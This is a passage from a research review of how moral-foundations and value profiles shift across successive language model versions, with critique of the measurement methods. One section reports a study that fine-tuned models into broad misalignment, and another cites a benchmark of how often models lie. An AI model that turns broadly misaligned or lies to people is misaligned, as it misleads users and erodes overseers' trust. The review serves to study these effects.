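In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023), Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues gave the MFQ-30 to Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM and to four versions, called engines, of GPT-3, the OpenAI family that preceded ChatGPT. Babbage and Curie were small, while DaVinci2 and DaVinci3, both from 2022, were much larger. OpenAI is believed to have trained DaVinci3 further with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of preference optimization. They excluded a fifth engine, Ada, because its replies had little to do with the questions.

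To get usable ratings, the researchers put an example before each item, such as "The sky is blue", with an arbitrary rating. They asked each item 50 times, varying the example's rating, and used the most common answer. Each foundation's score is the average of its six items, from 0 to 5. They then compared each model with nine groups of people, made up of liberals, moderates and conservatives from each of three populations (anonymous internet users, American students and Korean students). The distance between a model and a group is the sum of the absolute differences between their scores on the five foundations, so it could reach 25.

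| Model | Nearest group | Distance to that group | Average distance to all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbage | American conservatives | 2.60 | 4.58 |
| Curie | Korean conservatives | 3.50 | 4.74 |
| DaVinci2 | Conservative internet users | 1.23 | 2.90 |
| DaVinci3 | Korean moderates | 1.82 | 2.81 |
| PaLM | Korean conservatives | 0.90 | 2.37 |

Four of the five models came closest to conservatives, although researchers often call language models liberal. DaVinci2, an engine from 2022, already rated care and fairness highest, by a modest margin, and authority lowest. It still came closest to conservatives because its five scores were closer together than a liberal's, and conservatives also weigh the foundations more evenly. For the other models, the distances from political groups alone don't show which foundation was rated highest.

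Comparing DaVinci2 with DaVinci3 is the closest this study comes to comparing generations. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that DaVinci3 is farther from human populations and suggest that reinforcement learning moved it away. That holds for the nearest group, but DaVinci3 is closer than DaVinci2 to five of the nine groups, including all three Korean ones, and its average distance is slightly smaller. These distances don't show whether care or fairness rose or fell. Both engines are 4.03 from liberal internet users, for example, even though their distances from other groups show that their profiles differ.

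The researchers also placed 50 unrelated passages of dialogue from books before the questionnaire. DaVinci2's fairness scores hardly varied, while its care scores varied more with the passage. A small difference in care between two engines could therefore come from the preceding text.

### Choosing between two or three foundations

A questionnaire lets a model rate everything as important, and its items may have appeared in the model's training data. To avoid both problems, Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o generate more than 2,500 new dilemmas for *From Stability to Inconsistency*. Each dilemma has six possible actions, one for each of the five foundations and one for liberty. GPT-4o also graded the dilemmas, and the researchers kept the best 1,079.

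In one dilemma, a manager at a software company finds a security flaw that exposes users' personal data. The care option is to tell all affected users at once and help them. The fairness option is to publish a full report and compensate anyone who loses money. The manager could instead fix the flaw quietly with the team (loyalty), follow higher management's instructions (authority), stop all other work to cleanse the software (purity), or give users tools to protect themselves (liberty).

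Each dilemma has six possible actions, which are presented to the model in four ways. The model answers yes or no to each action separately, then chooses between two actions for all 15 pairs, among three for all 20 triples, and among all six at once. The options appear in random order. The paper gives pairwise and three-way results for GPT-3.5 (2022), GPT-4o (2024), Claude 3 (early 2024) and Claude 3.5 (mid-2024), which allows one comparison between versions in each family. GPT-4 was released between the two GPT versions.

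Care won every pairing in all four models, and fairness won every pairing except the one with care. The table shows each foundation's win percentage, averaged over its five pairings. The last column averages loyalty, authority and purity.

| Model | Care | Fairness | Liberty | Binding foundations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 69.4 | 60.8 | 49.4 | 40.1 |
| GPT-4o | 72.0 | 58.6 | 54.2 | 38.4 |
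| Claude 3 | 67.6 | 62.2 | 55.6 | 38.2 |
| Claude 3.5 | 69.8 | 65.0 | 50.2 | 38.3 |

The ranking of care and fairness is the same in all four rows, and their joint lead over the binding foundations grew slightly, from 25.0 to 26.9 percentage points in GPT and from 26.7 to 29.1 in Claude. With 1,079 dilemmas, the choice of dilemmas alone could shift the gap between two versions by about four points on any one pairing. Averages over five pairings vary less, but changes of about two points are still too small to support strong conclusions.

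Some individual pairings changed more. GPT-3.5 chose fairness over liberty 63% of the time, and GPT-4o did so only 55% of the time. From Claude 3 to Claude 3.5, the rate of choosing care over liberty rose from 61% to 70%, but the rate of choosing care over authority fell from 68% to 63%. Liberty changed most clearly in both families, rising in GPT and falling in Claude. The paper labels the Claude models only by version number, and Anthropic offered each version in more than one size, so a difference in size may explain part of the change in Claude.

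In the three-way choices, each option would win a third of the time by chance. Offered care, loyalty and purity, for example, Claude 3 chose care 49% of the time and Claude 3.5 chose it 52% of the time. Sixteen of the 20 triples include care or fairness, and all four models chose one of those two most often in each of them. The model families differed on the four triples that contain both. Both GPT versions preferred care in all four, while Claude 3 preferred fairness in three and Claude 3.5 was evenly split.

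Whether GPT's fairness score rose or fell also depends on the choice format. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, it fell by about two points in the pairwise choices but rose from 36.1% to 39.0% in the three-way choices, averaged over the ten triples that included fairness.

### Choosing among six, or judging one at a time

For the other two formats, Jotautaitė and colleagues give results for three successive versions of each family. The figures are percentages. The last column shows how often a model said yes, averaged over the six kinds of action.

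| Model | Care, six options | Fairness, six options | Care, yes/no | Fairness, yes/no | All actions, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 33 | 27 | 97 | 79 | 82 |
| GPT-4 | 21 | 39 | 95 | 82 | 84 |
| GPT-4o | 29 | 33 | 91 | 68 | 73 |
| Claude 2 | 22 | 20 | 76 | 65 | 52 |
| Claude 3 | 26 | 36 | 65 | 48 | 39 |
| Claude 3.5 | 28 | 37 | 88 | 71 | 68 |

Care and fairness stayed the highest-rated foundations in both the GPT and Claude families, though their separate scores changed a great deal. When models chose among all six actions, the two foundations together made up 60%, 60% and 62% of choices for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o respectively. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, care fell by 12 points and fairness rose by 12, and GPT-4o partly reversed both changes. Claude 2 did not pick exactly one action in 24% of cases. Care and fairness made up 55% of the choices it did make, compared with 62%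 for Claude 3 and 65% for Claude 3.5.

GPT-4o also chose care over fairness 60% of the time when it had only those two options, but it picked fairness more often than care when it had all six. The extra options may draw more choices away from care than from fairness, so the model isn't necessarily contradicting itself. Still, which of the two comes first can depend on how many options the model has.

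The answers to yes/no questions give the least support to the claim that care and fairness rank highest. Care came first in all nine models tested this way, but fairness came fifth of six in every GPT version. The paper says the pattern holds for every model except the GPT family and Llama 3 70B, but its figures show that fairness also came fifth in Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Fairness came second only in the Claude models, and in Claude 3.5 it tied with liberty. Fairness may rank lower on these questions because fairness actions, such as a public report with compensation, are often the best of several options but are easier to object to when judged alone.

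Claude's yes/no scores also show that a foundation's score can rise while its lead shrinks. Claude 3.5 accepted care actions 23 points more often than Claude 3, but it accepted all kinds of action more readily, and care's lead over the model's average fell from 26 points to 20. The main change was a greater readiness to say yes, which a reader who saw only the care score could mistake for a large rise in concern for others.

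The dilemmas may favour care and fairness. The researchers concede that these foundations are generally better represented in the dataset than purity, and that equally compelling options were hard to write. A model might reject "cleansing the software" because it is a strange response to a security flaw, rather than because it cares little about purity. The study also has no human baseline, so it can't show whether people would choose care less often. These problems weaken the evidence that care and fairness rank first, but they matter less for changes between versions, because every version answered the same dilemmas.

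Two or three versions per family are very few for establishing a trend. M. Z. Naser's "Tracing moral value drift across large language model generations..." (*Technology in Society*, 2026) addresses the question more directly. According to Kaplan, it traces changes in moral values across released editions of 14 models. Kaplan adds that neither this study nor the similar ones in the same survey reports the smallest change its measurements could detect. Kaplan's summary omits the instrument and the direction of the changes, so it is not evidence for or against a stable lead for care and fairness.

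### Results in which another foundation comes first

Jotautaitė and colleagues found one exception among the six-way choices. Llama 3 70B chose the authority action 37% of the time, care 31% and fairness 17%. Llama 3.1 405B, released a few months later in 2024, chose authority only 8% of the time, fairness 34% and care 31%. This is the largest reordering between versions in the study, but the later model is also nearly six times the size of the earlier one. Llama 3 70B was also the least consistent model across the four formats. It often picked authority from a list but rejected the same kind of action in a yes/no question.

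*AI Through the Human Lens* (Kundu and Goswami, 2025) extended the MFQ-30 with 360 new questions covering the five foundations and liberty, and had three models rate them from 0 to 5. Liberty scored highest in all three, averaging 4.38 for Llama 3.3 70B, 3.93 for DeepSeek V3 and 4.67 for Mixtral 8x22B. Care averaged between 3.03 and 3.57 across the models, and fairness between 3.03 and 3.17. In Llama 3.3 and Mixtral, purity also scored higher than care and fairness.

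The new questions may explain this result. Fifty-two people answered 60 of them, and their average ratings were 3.3 for authority, 2.9 for care and 2.3 for fairness, which tied with liberty for the lowest. People rate care and fairness highest on the standard questionnaire, so the new questions probably don't measure the same concerns. The study also compares three unrelated models rather than versions of one.

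Even on the standard vignettes, it is uncertain whether care and fairness rate higher than purity. Oliver and colleagues found that their six chat models rated care and fairness violations significantly more severely than loyalty or authority violations, but they list no significant difference between purity and either care or fairness. The Mistral model averaged 2.75 for fairness and 2.74 for purity.

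The most recent profiles are also the least favourable to care. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) had ten models make about 1,713 choices each between pairs of single acts, and used the results to give every act an Elo rating. An act gains points when the model chooses it over another, and the ratings centre on 1,000. Averaged over the ten models, the acts for authority scored 1,019, loyalty 1,009, fairness 1,005, care 994 and purity 972. Authority came first in eight models and loyalty in two. Care came fourth of five in eight models, second in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and third in Qwen3-Max.

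Six of these models date from 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5, Kimi-K2.5, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-Flash. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is probably the newest model with published scores on all five foundations. Its ratings were 1,018 for authority, 1,013 for fairness, 1,008 for loyalty, 993 for care and 965 for purity.

These figures don't show that care collapsed between 2024 and 2026. Authority's average lead over care is only 25 points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 54% of the time. In the pairwise dilemmas of 2025, by contrast, GPT-4o chose care over authority 69% of the time. Each rating also applies to a particular act, so a less compelling set of care acts would lower care's average in every model. Separating the change of acts from the change of models would require running one set of items on both older and newer models. The 1,079 dilemmas could be given to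 GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, or the newer pairs of acts to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

### Scores near the top of the scale

A model that already gives every care item the highest rating can't score higher, however its training changes. This ceiling effect also distorts care's lead over other foundations. Suppose one version rates care 5, the maximum, and loyalty 3, and training makes the next version half a point more inclined to agree with every item. Loyalty rises to 3.5 but care stays at 5, so the lead falls from 2.0 to 1.5 even though the model's relative concern for the two has not changed.

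In the Norwegian sample that Andersen and Dichas use, a person has to be more than two standard deviations above average to reach the maximum on care. Some models appear to reach it. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) includes MFQ-2 results for a full-size model and its smaller "mini" and "nano" versions. It scores each foundation between two opposite poles, so scores can be negative. The unmodified full-size and mini models both scored −0.50 on care, with a standard deviation of zero, while the nano model scored −0.30. No score in the results is farther from zero than −0.50, so that is probably the end of the scale, where a model endorses care completely.

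In the dilemma study's yes/no answers, care's lead also shrinks as acceptance approaches 100%. GPT-4 accepted 84% of all actions and 95% of care actions, a lead of 11 points. Claude 3 accepted 39% of all actions and 65% of care actions, a lead of 26 points. Across all nine models, care's lead falls as overall acceptance rises, except that Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which are close together, are out of order. Much of the variation in care's lead on these questions therefore probably reflects how close a model is to 100%, rather than how much it favours care.

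Identical answers can also hide change. Abdulhai and colleagues report that DaVinci2's answers varied on all of the first ten items of the questionnaire, while DaVinci3 gave the same answer every time on five of them, including both care items. They warn that models trained with reinforcement learning answer so confidently that the measurement loses sensitivity. The fixed answers aren't necessarily at the top of the scale, because one of the five items concerns purity and another concerns tradition. Scoring the most common answer makes the problem worse, because a model that used to answer "5" in 90% of runs and now does so in 60% gets the same score.

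When a score is near the top of its scale, a fall is much easier to detect than a rise. Answers vary little there, so even a small drop stands out. Kaplan found that 30 questions were enough to detect a change of about 3 percentage points in a model that started near the top, but in models with noisier answers the change had to be 6 to 11 points. A care score that stays at the maximum through several versions is therefore good evidence that care has not fallen much, though care may have become stronger without changing the score.

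Forced choices avoid most of this problem, because care would have to win every pairing to reach the maximum score, and even against loyalty it won between 83% and 87% of pairings. The vignettes also leave some room for higher ratings. DeepSeek V-3, the harshest of the six models that Oliver and colleagues tested, averaged 3.13 out of 4 for care and 3.15 for fairness, although 4 was its most common fairness rating. Models' ratings can also keep moving further from people's on such a scale, and Kirgis found that more capable models differ more from the human baseline on the vignettes.

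### Equality and proportionality

The MFQ-2 replaces fairness with equality and proportionality. The results in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* suggest that models don't treat these as two forms of one concern, so a single fairness score may hide differences between them. The unmodified full-size model scored −0.34 on proportionality and +0.23 on equality. The mini model scored −0.43 and +0.04, and the nano model −0.22 and 0.00. In all three, care and proportionality were both negative, while equality was near zero or positive.

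If negative scores mean endorsement, these models favour rewarding merit and are neutral or slightly negative about equal shares. American progressives, to whom researchers often compare language models, stress care and especially equality. A high fairness score on the older questionnaire could therefore hide a clear difference between a model and the progressives it supposedly resembles. Part of that difference may arise because the equality items focus narrowly on money and rewards.

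The study also shows that averaging proportionality and equality into one fairness score can hide a change. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the models on trivia data that made them broadly misaligned, meaning they also behaved badly on unrelated questions. In the full-size model, proportionality rose from −0.34 to +0.24 and equality fell from +0.23 to −0.33, but their average barely changed, from −0.055 to −0.045. The near-perfect cancellation is partly luck, because the equality answers varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.33 after the training. Averaged across the three model sizes, the two scores still moved differently but less symmetrically, with proportionality moving by 0.51 and equality by only 0.12.

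This was deliberate damage to a model rather than an ordinary update, so it shows that equality and proportionality can diverge, not that they have diverged between released versions. Testing that requires separate MFQ-2 scores for the two foundations in successive versions. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) scores them separately for four models, repeating the questionnaire 100 times in each of eight languages. The MFQ-2 answers that Haslett and colleagues collected would be enough to track both foundations through three OpenAI releases.

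## Have newer models given less weight to loyalty, authority and purity?

Language models judge disloyalty less severely than people do, and among OpenAI's models the gap probably widened after GPT-3.5. The claim that newer models in general give less weight to loyalty, authority and purity comes mainly from Kirgis, who reports that larger and newer models diverge from human ratings as they give less weight to loyalty and authority. Kirgis inferred this trend from a chart and did not test it. Purity fits the trend least well, since several recent models rank purity violations among the worst acts.

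### How models' ratings differ from people's

Kirgis gave 116 of the Moral Foundations Vignettes to 21 models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, the newest from the first half of 2025. Each model rated each scene on the usual scale from 0 to 4 in a separate request, so earlier answers could not influence later ones. Each foundation had about 16 scenes, and another 15 showed someone breaking only a social convention, such as by refusing to replace an old rotary phone.

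On average, the models rated violations of loyalty, authority and purity less severely than people did, and violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely. The gap was widest for loyalty, and OpenAI's models rated disloyal acts especially leniently. Because these averages pool all of each developer's models, they allow comparisons between developers, such as OpenAI and xAI, but not between generations, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.5.

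People also rate disloyalty as the mildest kind of violation. In the 2015 study that introduced the vignettes, average human ratings ranged from 2.0 for loyalty to 2.8 for purity. Models and people therefore order the foundations in roughly the same way, but models rate disloyalty as even milder. Oliver and colleagues found an average loyalty rating of 1.50 in six chat models, half a point below the human average.

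The paper exaggerates in calling its human sample nationally representative. The 2015 team recruited 510 Americans aged 18 to 40 from an online panel, with equal numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives. It then dropped 94 who failed attention checks, which left the 416 whom Kirgis uses as a baseline. If Americans over 40 judge disloyalty more harshly, the gaps between models and the country as a whole are larger than reported.

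### The chart behind the claim

The evidence for a trend is a chart that Kirgis made with principal component analysis, a method for showing data with many measurements in two dimensions. Each model starts as a list of ratings, one per vignette. The method subtracts each vignette's average rating across all respondents, then finds the weighted combination of vignettes on which the respondents differ most. This becomes the horizontal axis. The vertical axis is the combination that captures most of the variation that remains. A model's position on either axis is

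position = sum over all vignettes of weight × (model's rating − average rating).

Suppose there were only two vignettes, one about loyalty with a weight of 0.8 and one about purity with a weight of 0.6. A model that rates both half a point below average would score 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.6 × (−0.5) = −0.7.

Kirgis also averages the weights of each foundation's vignettes and draws the result as an arrow pointing towards the models that judge violations of that foundation most severely. The horizontal axis mainly reflects loyalty. The vertical axis separates models that are relatively severe about purity from models that are relatively severe about fairness and liberty. Kirgis plots the human baseline as a point alongside the models.

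| Developer | Models | Position in the chart |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, o3-mini | Those after GPT-3.5 Turbo cluster to the left of all other models |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus, 3.5 Haiku, 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet | More capable and recent models lie far from people |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro | More capable and recent models lie far from people |
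| Meta | Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Scout | Closer to people |
| DeepSeek | V3, R1 | Closer to people |
| xAI | Grok 2, Grok 3 | Closer to people |

According to Kirgis, almost every developer's models move further from the human point as they grow in size and capability. They give less weight to "foundations like loyalty and authority", a list that does not mention purity, and more to care, fairness and liberty. The exceptions are Meta, DeepSeek and xAI, which account for seven of the 21 models, including recent and capable ones such as Grok 3 and DeepSeek R1. The paper's discussion section nevertheless extends the trend to all major developers.

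Meta's and xAI's models may be closer to people partly because they give more severe ratings in general. They were the only models that rated breaches of social convention, such as using an old rotary phone, at least as severely as people did. A model that rates such breaches severely probably gives higher ratings overall, which would raise its loyalty score towards the human average even if it gave loyalty no special weight.

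Kirgis also analysed the models' short explanations of their ratings, measuring how closely the words matched a vocabulary for each foundation. xAI's models used the language of care and fairness less than models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This supports the finding that developers differ, but it doesn't show whether successive versions do.

### Weaknesses in the evidence for a trend

With so few versions per developer, a trend can easily appear by chance. Four models can be ordered in 24 ways, so a family of four would line up perfectly by release date one time in 24 even if date made no difference. Anthropic and Google have four models each, and the paper does not report a perfect order for either. OpenAI has six, and the oldest stands apart from the rest, but if one of six models stands apart, there is a one in six chance that it will be the oldest by luck.

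The analysis of this trend may also have been an afterthought. The paper presents the effect of size as one of its hypotheses, but Kirgis's slides from an earlier presentation list three hypotheses and three findings, none about size or version. It is unclear which models the chart includes, because the paper's appendix describes the underlying data as 16 sets of responses to 100 vignettes rather than responses from 21 models to 116 vignettes.

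Size and release date are hard to separate in this sample. Claude 3 Opus is the oldest of the four Claude models but belongs to Anthropic's largest size class. If size causes models to differ from people, Claude 3 Opus should differ most of the four, but if release date does, it should differ least. The text does not say how much it differs. The two Llama 3.1 models offer the cleanest comparison of size because Meta released them together, but Meta is one of the exceptions. Some of the newer models also reason before they answer, which is a third possible cause.

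The human baseline is about a decade old. Its age does not affect the measured difference between two versions of a model, because both are compared with the same baseline. But an old baseline can make a model seem to move away from people when it has moved towards them. Suppose people rated loyalty violations 2.0 in 2015 but would rate them 1.6 today, and a model's rating falls from 1.8 to 1.5 between versions. Its distance from the 2015 sample grows from 0.2 to 0.5, but its distance from people today shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1.

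Kirgis also scored the developers' models in different ways. For xAI's models and OpenAI's non-reasoning models, the score is the sum of the three most probable ratings, each multiplied by its probability. For all the others, it is the average of ten sampled answers. Suppose a model assigns these probabilities to its ratings of a loyalty scene:

| Rating | Probability | Rating × probability |
|---|---|---|
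| 0 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The true average is 1.80, and repeated sampling would come close to it. The three most probable ratings are 1, 2 and 3, and their sum, weighted by probability, is 1.60. The formula therefore makes the model look 0.2 points more lenient than an identical model scored by sampling. Dividing 1.60 by 0.90, the total probability of the three ratings, would give 1.78.

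Leaving out probability can lower a score but never raise it, so the method may exaggerate how much more lenient OpenAI's models are than Anthropic's or Google's. This does not explain the whole pattern, since xAI's models score closer to people under the same formula, and the OpenAI cluster seems to include o3-mini, which Kirgis scored by sampling instead. Among OpenAI's other models, the error probably makes the trend look smaller than it is, because newer models tend to concentrate their probability on fewer answers, so the formula leaves out less of it.

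That concentration could, however, make a model's distribution of answers less like people's without changing its preferred answer. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) measured how likely models were to choose an action that breaks a moral rule. An early model, Llama 2 7B, often gave probabilities between 25% and 75%, while GPT-5.1 and Llama 3.1 70B usually gave probabilities near 0% or 100%. In the Llama and Qwen families, both larger models and newer versions gave more extreme probabilities.

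People might rate a loyalty scene 2.0 on average, while an older model answers "1" 60% of the time and "2" 40% of the time, for an average of 1.4. If its successor always answers "1", the gap from people grows from 0.6 to 1.0, even though the most likely answer hasn't changed. Kirgis's data could show how much of the movement arises this way, because the ten samples and the answer probabilities each show the spread of a model's ratings.

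### Self-driving cars and the Political Compass

Two older lines of research compared successive versions of models more directly, though neither used the moral foundations. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* asked 52 models which of two groups a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The groups differed in features such as number, age, species and whether they were obeying the law. The researchers estimated how much each of nine features affected a model's choices, then calculated the distance between those estimates and people's.

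| Model line | Distance from human judgments, oldest to newest |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, then GPT-4o | 0.6–0.8, then 0.9–1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3, 3.5, 3.5 (October 2024) | 1.2, 0.9, 1.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, preview and later versions | 0.9, then up to 1.1 |
| Llama 70B: 3, 3.1, 3.3 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 |
| Gemma 2B: 1, 1.1, 2 | 1.1, 1.2, 2.0 |

In four of these five lines, the later versions ended up further from people than the earlier ones, so the result agrees with Kirgis more than it conflicts. The main exception is Claude Sonnet, which moved closer between versions 3 and 3.5.

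The two studies' findings on model size seem to conflict. In the car dilemmas, larger open models were closer to people, with a rank correlation of −0.54 between size and distance from human judgments. But most of those models had between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and the smallest often reversed ordinary human preferences, for instance by sparing the smaller group. Kirgis tested no open models of that kind. Models may approach human judgments as they grow from very small to medium size, then move away as they grow larger.

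A model can also be distant from people because it shares their preference but applies it more strongly. GPT-4 favoured larger groups, as people do, but with an effect above 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for people on the same scale. The feature closest to authority is whether the pedestrians are obeying the law. GPT-4 gave it a weight of 0.6 and the newer GPT-4o 0.8, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 for people. Obeying a traffic signal is not the same as respecting a parent or a boss, but this result does not suggest that OpenAI's models were losing regard for rules in general.

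The other line of research used the Political Compass Test, an online quiz that places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. In *Turning right?*, a 2025 paper in *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications*, Chinese researchers gave the test's 62 questions to several versions of ChatGPT, repeating them more than 3,000 times with each model, according to Euronews (2025). The answers stayed in the libertarian-left quarter of the test, but Gizmodo reports that newer versions of both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 moved to the right on economic and social questions.

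Other comparisons of OpenAI's models gave similar results. In *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (2024), the economic score rose from −6.59 for GPT-3.5 to −5.40 for GPT-4, and the social score rose from −6.07 to −4.73. Negative scores are left on the economic axis and libertarian on the social axis, and the lowest possible score on each is −10. The researchers called the difference negligible. *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (Aksoy, Weber and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 and also found that newer versions appear less left-leaning.

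Part of this shift may come from the test. Faulborn and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, found that the Political Compass exaggerates the bias of GPT-3.5, the usual starting point for these comparisons. Larger size can also shift scores in the opposite direction from a newer version. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* gave the same test to seven open models in 14 languages and found that larger models scored further towards the libertarian left. If the same applies to moral ratings, mixing size with release date, as Kirgis does, could hide their opposing effects.

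A model could move right on the Political Compass and still become more lenient about disloyalty. The test covers policies and social attitudes, while the vignettes describe private misconduct and avoid overtly political content. A model that changes its answers from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" also moves towards the centre without changing sides on any question. The two results would conflict if low loyalty ratings meant that models were becoming more left-wing. But OpenAI's models apparently became more lenient about disloyalty after GPT-3.5 while their political answers moved right, so political orientation is probably not the main reason for the change.

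### Loyalty, authority and purity in models from 2025 and 2026

The three binding foundations tend to rise and fall together across the models that Kirgis tested, but not always. Loyalty dominates the horizontal axis of the chart and purity matters more on the vertical one, so two models can differ on loyalty but match on purity. Studies of newer models show this difference more clearly, but none repeats the comparison with human ratings on successive versions, so they show where recent models stand, not how they have changed.

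Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) come closest to a replication in *Do large language models rank moral values?* They used the same collection of vignettes but showed models two at a time and asked which was morally worse. They split care into physical and emotional harm, which gave seven kinds of violation and 21 possible pairs. Each of five models judged six sets of vignettes, ranging from the most severe to the least, with each pair shown in both orders.

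Averaged over all 12 combinations of scenes and order, the choices of each of four models formed a consistent ranking. The fifth model, Llama 4, made choices that formed cycles, in which A was worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A.

| Model | Ranking, from worst to least bad |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and Gemini | physical harm, purity, liberty, fairness, emotional harm, authority, loyalty |
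| DeepSeek | physical harm, liberty, purity, fairness, emotional harm, authority, loyalty |
| Grok | physical harm, liberty, purity, fairness, authority, emotional harm, loyalty |

Loyalty came last in all four rankings and authority came close to last, but purity came above fairness in every one. Most people in an earlier experiment with the same design also put physical harm first and loyalty last, so ranking loyalty last does not by itself set models apart from people.

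These rankings are averages, and the individual rankings behind them vary a lot. Wasson and colleagues found a consistent ranking in only 36 of the 60 individual sets, and for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok no individual ranking matched the averaged one. Reversing the order of the two scenes changed the result in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, this alone moved purity from second place to last in Grok's ranking and loyalty from last place to third. Still, averaging alone does not explain the low position of loyalty and authority. They filled the bottom two places in 20 of the 36 consistent rankings (56%), while a random ranking would put them there about 5% of the time. Purity was the least stable, appearing at both the top and the bottom.

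Models show less concern about purity on the older questionnaire, the MFQ-30. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave it to nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in English and Chinese. Care and fairness generally scored above loyalty, authority and purity, and purity was clearly below the midpoint of the scale. The questionnaire and the vignettes probably give different results because they cover different kinds of purity. The MFQ-30's purity questions include the value of chastity, while every purity vignette involves something physically disgusting, such as urinating in a public pool. A model can reject traditional sexual morality and still condemn urinating in the pool. Comparing an old model's vignette ratings with a new model's questionnaire scores could therefore suggest a large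 drop in concern about purity when only the instrument had changed.

Loyalty is also hard to measure on the questionnaire because models often don't answer the items about it. Shao and colleagues got no usable answer to 26.67% of the loyalty items, compared with 13.32% of items across all seven of their questionnaires. Models may treat loyalty questions as inapplicable because they have no country or family. A loyalty score then depends on which items a model answered, and a newer version could score differently just because it answers fewer of them. The models also scored higher on loyalty, authority and purity in Chinese than in English. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored relatively high on authority and purity, which fits Kirgis's chart, where earlier DeepSeek models are near the human baseline. But it left 37.81% of all items unanswered, so its scores are less certain than those of the Claude models,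 which left about 3% unanswered.

*Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* asked models which of two people, each described by one act, is morally better. The resulting Elo ratings put authority first and purity last, which appears to reverse the vignette rankings but may be consistent with them. Of the 229 acts, 94 came from the vignettes, all of which show wrongdoing. A low rating for purity could therefore mean that models judge impure acts harshly, and a high rating for authority could mean that they judge disobedience mildly. Both readings would match Wasson and colleagues. However, the set also includes good acts, and a foundation with more of them would rate higher even if models judged its violations just as harshly. Separate averages for good and bad acts would distinguish between these explanations.

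There is the least evidence about change between versions for authority and purity. In Jotautaitė and colleagues' forced choices, the average win rate of the three binding foundations fell by less than two points from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and hardly changed from Claude 3 to Claude 3.5. If OpenAI's models became more lenient about disloyalty over this period, the change was too small, or too specific to loyalty, to show up in that average.

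### Does training for honesty lower loyalty ratings?

Kirgis suggests that models are lenient about disloyalty because loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers reward in post-training. Many of the loyalty vignettes involve this conflict. In one, a mayor says that the neighbouring town is much better than his own. In another, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. Both men embarrass their group but may be telling the truth. The psychologists who wrote the vignettes looked for public behaviour that threatens a group's reputation, so many of the scenes involve someone saying something unflattering.

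The honesty explanation also accounts for the severe ratings of fairness violations, since the fairness vignettes mostly show cheating, including lying about hours worked. A general liberal slant explains those ratings less well. Among the people who rated the vignettes in 2015, conservatives judged disloyalty more harshly than liberals did, but political ideology had no clear relation to how harshly people judged the fairness vignettes.

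Another possible explanation is that models trained mainly to avoid harm may find the loyalty scenes mild because nobody gets hurt. The vignettes leave obvious harm out of these scenes to avoid mixing loyalty with care. However, this doesn't explain the purity results well, because many of the purity scenes have no victim either, and Wasson and colleagues found that models often rank them near the top.

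Rewriting the scenes would separate honesty from loyalty. Models could rate one version in which the mayor sincerely believes that the other town is better and another in which he says so falsely to win favour there. A third scene could show disloyalty without any statement, such as a player secretly helping a rival team. If honesty explains the models' leniency, they should be more lenient than people mainly in the first case, and the difference should be larger in newer versions. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (Powdthavee, 2026) already includes scenes that set loyalty against honesty, as controls in a study of how six models judge matters such as bribery and tax evasion in nine languages. Researchers could reuse them alongside loyalty scenes in which honesty plays no part.

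One could also check whether models that value honesty more are more lenient about disloyalty. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) estimates how much a model prefers honest outcomes, such as admitting to forgetting a friend's birthday, over dishonest ones, such as lying about it. Models with a stronger preference for honesty also lied less often in its tests. A correlation between that preference and low loyalty ratings would support Kirgis but would not establish the cause, because models from one developer have much else in common. A stronger test would take two copies of the same open model, train one on examples of honesty and the other on an equal amount of unrelated material, and then give the vignettes to both. If the first copy became more lenient about the sincere mayor but not about the player who secretly helps a rival, training for honesty would be the likely cause.

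## How have Schwartz value profiles changed across model families?

Models tested with Schwartz's own questionnaires since 2023 have mostly rated universalism, benevolence and self-direction near the top and power at the bottom. This order holds for models from several developers, but the questionnaire studies compare different models far more often than successive versions of the same model. The study that follows families across releases, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), uses a different survey. It concludes that profiles grow more concentrated with each generation, but its figures for GPT models after 2022 don't support that.

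### Which values lead and which trail

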